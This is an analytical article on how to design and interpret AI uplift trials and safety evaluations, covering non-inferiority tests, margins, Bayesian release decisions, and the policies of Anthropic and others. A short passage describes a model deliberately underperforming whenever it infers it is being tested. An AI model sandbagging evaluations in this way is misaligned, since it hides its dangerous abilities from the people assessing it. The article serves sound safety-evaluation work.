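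Later work suggests that the result no longer describes current models well. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They focused on a planning step in the second core task, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the people with AI as getting this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 completed the task.

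The low success rate was therefore due partly to bad advice from the models and partly to a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but their analysis can't show how much more because nobody has yet tested novices in the laboratory with better advice.

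METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and needed a team of four for more than a year, but most of the cost was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. Planners of the next trial would also have a measured success rate for novices without AI (6.6%), whereas planners of the first had to guess (18.8%).

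## Using null results in safety decisions

Somebody has to decide whether to release the model even when a trial gives an unclear result. That decision may depend less on the data than on which claim the evaluators assume is true until the data contradict it.

Suppose 400 people attempt a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. With the model, 40 of 200 people succeed, and without it, 36 of 200 do. The estimated uplift is 2 percentage points (20% minus 18%), with a standard error of

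√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) = 3.92 points.

The usual null hypothesis is that the model gives no uplift. The estimate is half a standard error above zero, and a model that gives no uplift would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. The result is not significant, so a company that releases its models unless a trial shows harm would release this one.

Suppose instead that the company has set a safety margin of 5 points, the largest uplift it will accept, and must show that the true uplift is smaller. The null hypothesis is now an uplift of 5 points or more. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 2 + 1.645 × 3.92 = 8.4 points, which is above the margin, so the company would not release the model even though the data are the same.

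The choice of null hypothesis also affects what kind of trial a company would want to run. If 18% of people succeed without the model and each test has a 5% error rate, the chances of release are:

| People per arm | Company needs proof of harm to stop; true uplift is 5 points | Company needs proof of safety to release; true uplift is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85% | 16% |
| 200 | 66% | 37% |
| 730 | 23% | 80% |
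| 2,000 | 1% | 99% |

A company that stops only for proof of harm can improve its chances by running a small trial. A company that needs proof of safety has to run a large one, and a model with a 5-point uplift still has only a 5% chance of release. The sample size for 80% power, if the true uplift is zero, is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.18 × 0.82 / 0.05² ≈ 730 per arm.

If the true uplift were 2 points, it would be only 3 points below the margin, and the trial would need about 2,100 people per arm.

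### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Testing against a 5-point limit in this way is a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. For uplift, "worse" means more dangerous, and the steps are:

1. Choose the safety margin and the error rate before the trial.
2. Estimate the uplift and its standard error.
3. Add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate to get the upper bound.
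4. Conclude that the uplift is acceptably small only if the upper bound is below the margin.

An equivalence test also sets a lower limit, so it can show that a change has little effect in either direction. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests each limit separately. With limits of −5 and +5 points, the example's data rule out a reduction of 5 points or more (p = 0.04) but not an increase of that size (p = 0.22), so they don't show equivalence. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval, here −4.5 to 8.5 points, lies between the limits gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% error rate and the true effect can't be beyond both limits at once.

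*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) describes conditional equivalence testing, a method Campbell and Gustafson proposed in 2018 to separate informative null results from inconclusive ones. Researchers first run an ordinary significance test. If it finds no significant difference, they run an equivalence test. If that test doesn't show equivalence, they must report the result as inconclusive, as they would in the example with 400 people.

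### Setting a margin, and getting around it

A margin should be based on how much harm decision-makers are willing to risk. If they expect 50 serious attempts at an attack and will accept at most one extra success, the margin is 2 percentage points. A trial would need about 4,600 people per arm to show that a model with no uplift stays within that margin. Drug regulators start from an established drug's benefit over a placebo, which they call M1, then set a smaller margin, M2, which is the largest loss of that benefit that doctors could accept.

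The margin's unit also matters, because a margin in percentage points allows a larger relative increase when the baseline rate is low. A 5-point margin allows the success rate to rise from 18% to 23%, an increase of about a quarter, or from 1% to 6%, which is six times as high.

A company could choose the margin after seeing the data. The example's upper bound of 8.5 points is above a 5-point margin but below a 10-point one, so the margin means little unless the company commits to it beforehand.

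Comparing each new model with the previous one also weakens the test. If each model is allowed to add as much as 5 points, four releases could add nearly 20. Comparing every model with people who have no AI prevents this.

A carelessly run trial can also help a model pass a safety test. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI, a true uplift of 6 points shrinks to 4.8, and a large enough trial would show an uplift below the 5-point margin. In an ordinary significance test, the same carelessness makes an effect harder to detect, so researchers who hope to find one have a reason to run the trial carefully.

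### The case for treating missed dangers as worse

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, at a 5% significance level. They recommend lenient corrections for multiple tests, an issue disputed after OpenAI's 2024 trial, and publishing the uncorrected p-values alongside. After a nonsignificant result, researchers should run an equivalence test before claiming that a model is safe.

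Existing studies fall well short of these standards. Of the nine in the review, four don't give a sample size, and the other five have samples ranging from 15 teams to 100 people.

At a 5% significance level, 95% power makes missed dangers only as rare as false alarms. The usual design allows 5% false alarms and 20% misses. An evaluator who considers misses worse could swap these rates and accept 20% false alarms and 5% misses. In a one-sided test, the swap requires no extra participants because the sample size depends on the sum of two normal quantiles, 1.645 + 0.84, which stays the same.

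Their example of an effect worth detecting, a fivefold increase in performance, is also far too large. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI. Detecting a rise to 25% with 95% power takes about 76 people per arm, but a trial of that size would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. Detecting the doubling with 95% power would take about 715 people per arm. The highest ratio in their review is 2.5, so a study designed to detect a fivefold effect could easily miss every effect the review lists. If fivefold were also the margin in an equivalence test, evaluators running a precise enough trial could declare a model safe even though it quadrupled the success rate.

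Vaccaro and colleagues offer the fivefold figure only as an illustration, and they are right that a trial should be designed around the smallest effect that would be worrying. But they don't explain how to determine that effect, which is the hardest part of setting a margin.

They also treat the ratio as infinite if nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, and say such a result calls for the closest scrutiny. But if only one person in a trial succeeds, that person will be in the AI arm half the time by chance. They also suggest accepting a harmless task as a stand-in if uplift on it correlates at 0.25 or higher with uplift on the dangerous task. A correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variance, so meeting a margin on the harmless task would be weak evidence about the dangerous one.

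### What caution costs

False alarms can restrict useful work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

Large trials take time and money. A trial with 730 people per arm would need almost ten times as many participants as the Active Site trial.

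Vaccaro and colleagues accept that repeating a large trial for every model could halt evaluation. They propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks and for models with a high predicted uplift. This would be much faster, but their review contains only nine measured ratios, from five studies with different tasks, which is too little data to predict uplift reliably.

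### Combining evidence with the costs of error

A decision-maker can include these costs directly. Let p be the probability, after the trial, that the model is dangerous, and let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if p × L is less than 1 − p, which means

p < 1 / (1 + L).

If releasing a dangerous model is ten times as costly, the company should release only if p is below about 9%.

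Bayes' rule gives p. Suppose the model in the example either has no uplift or has an uplift of 5 points, which would make it dangerous. The likelihood ratio of the observed 2-point difference is

exp(−[(2 − 5)² − (2 − 0)²] / (2 × 3.92²)) = 0.85,

so the result is almost as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds by 0.85 gives these decisions:

| Probability of danger before the trial | After the trial | L = 2 | L = 10 | L = 100 |
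|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| 20% | 18% | Release | Hold | Hold |
| 5% | 4.3% | Release | Release | Hold |
| 1% | 0.9% | Release | Release | Release |

The trial changes only the decision in the bottom right corner, where the prior probability was almost at the threshold. A trial with 730 people per arm that found no difference would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, which would reduce a 20% probability of danger to about 1%.

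*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses the same rule to calculate how many prompts must pass without a failure. With L = 100 and even prior odds, the likelihood ratio must fall to 0.01. If the dangerous failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is half that, that takes 915 prompts. If the dangerous rate is 0.01%, it takes about 92,000.

People can disagree about the prior, and a company could pick one that favours release. Tanboga therefore recommends repeating the analysis with sceptical, optimistic and pessimistic priors to check whether the conclusion changes. One of his examples is a trial of an artificial lung for patients with severe lung failure. After 60 days, 35% of treated patients and 46% of the others had died, and the published conclusion was that mortality was not significantly lower (p = 0.09). A later Bayesian analysis found an 88% probability that the treatment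 saves lives, even with a strongly sceptical prior. In a safety evaluation, a sign of danger may likewise be more likely than not to be real, even if it is not statistically significant.

Companies can often add safeguards instead of choosing between an unrestricted release and none. With some invented costs, and the 18% probability of danger from the table, the options compare as follows:

| Action | Cost if dangerous | Cost if safe | Expected cost |
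|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 100 | 0 | 18 |
| Release with safeguards | 12 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Releasing with safeguards has the lowest expected loss for any probability of danger between about 2% and 80%. An inconclusive trial will often leave the probability in that range. This conclusion assumes that the safeguards work, which requires separate evidence.

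### When several null results add up

Trials that are inconclusive alone can be informative when pooled. Suppose five independent trials all get the example's result, 40 successes with the model and 36 without. None meets the 5-point margin alone, but pooling them reduces the standard error to 1.75 points and the upper bound to 4.9 points, just inside the margin. With eleven such trials, the 2-point uplift would be statistically significant in a one-sided test and its upper bound would be about 4 points, so the pooled result would show a real effect that is small enough to accept. The analyst must include every trial, because leaving out the unfavourable ones would bias the pooled estimate.

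Shared flaws limit how much additional tests can reduce uncertainty. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each of five independent tests, and a safe model always passes, then passing all five lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 50% to 0.24%. But if there is also a 10% chance that all five tests share a flaw that completely hides the danger, a dangerous model would pass all five about 10% of the time. The probability of danger would then fall only to 9%, and more tests of the same kind would not lower it noticeably further.

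Weak elicitation, or failing to bring out a model's full ability, is one such flaw. If a model can do 30% of a set of dangerous tasks with good tools but only 2% without them, 10,000 runs without the tools will estimate the 2% rate very precisely and won't reveal the 30% rate. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

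A model might also underperform deliberately. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* explains, if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, every result reflects that strategy, which limits how much all the tests together can reveal. Checking the tests on another model known to be dangerous helps only partly, because that model may not hide its abilities.

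### How Anthropic has handled inconclusive results

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include stronger protection against theft of the model and classifiers that block help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic had not yet determined to be far enough below one. Anthropic said it didn't know whether Opus 4 needed them. It called the decision "precautionary and provisional" and said that clearly ruling out the risk was "not possible" in the way it had been for earlier models. Under this policy, an inconclusive result led to stronger safeguards.

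Anthropic did base two other decisions in the same announcement on findings of insufficient capability. It ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4, and that Claude Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3. Vaccaro and colleagues list Opus 4's uplift in Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial as significant and Sonnet 4's as not significant. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't say that this trial decided either case, and comparing significance labels would have been a weak basis for treating the models differently.

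By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests for biological risk. Anthropic could therefore no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic kept the precautionary safeguards, and acknowledged that its uncertainty was a weak basis for asking other companies to act.

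Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. A null result is one input to Anthropic's regular risk reports, which combine test results with evidence about safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy doesn't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. An earlier version included a numerical safety buffer, but Anthropic found in a 2024 review that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer.

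In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, the report that accompanied the model, Anthropic judged that the model was below the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed both models below the same threshold "with some uncertainty", and Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards. In an outside review, MCNAIR noted that this finding depended on human-intensive evaluations, which are hard to run on a large scale.

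For the newest models, public release depends mainly on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

### Other developers and the EU code

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to track whether models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Google's to track help with "high impact cyber attacks". Neither phrase sets a numerical margin, so someone has to decide how much help is meaningful before a trial can show that a model gives less. The companies' tasks and scoring also differ too much to compare their results.

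The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary guide to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. It often calls for methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. A nonsignificant result from a small trial would not conclusively rule one out. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the required risk analysis goes beyond evaluations, and that developers must also gather information that doesn't depend on the model and work out how harm could occur in practice.

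According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and that match the abilities of likely attackers. Examples include giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

The code also requires independent outside evaluations but exempts a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that this judgement depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. Statistically, "similarly safe" is a claim of equivalence or non-inferiority, so a nonsignificant difference between two benchmark scores is not enough to support it. On a 200-question benchmark where both models score about 50%, a paired comparison with one answer per question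 would usually miss a true difference of 5 points.
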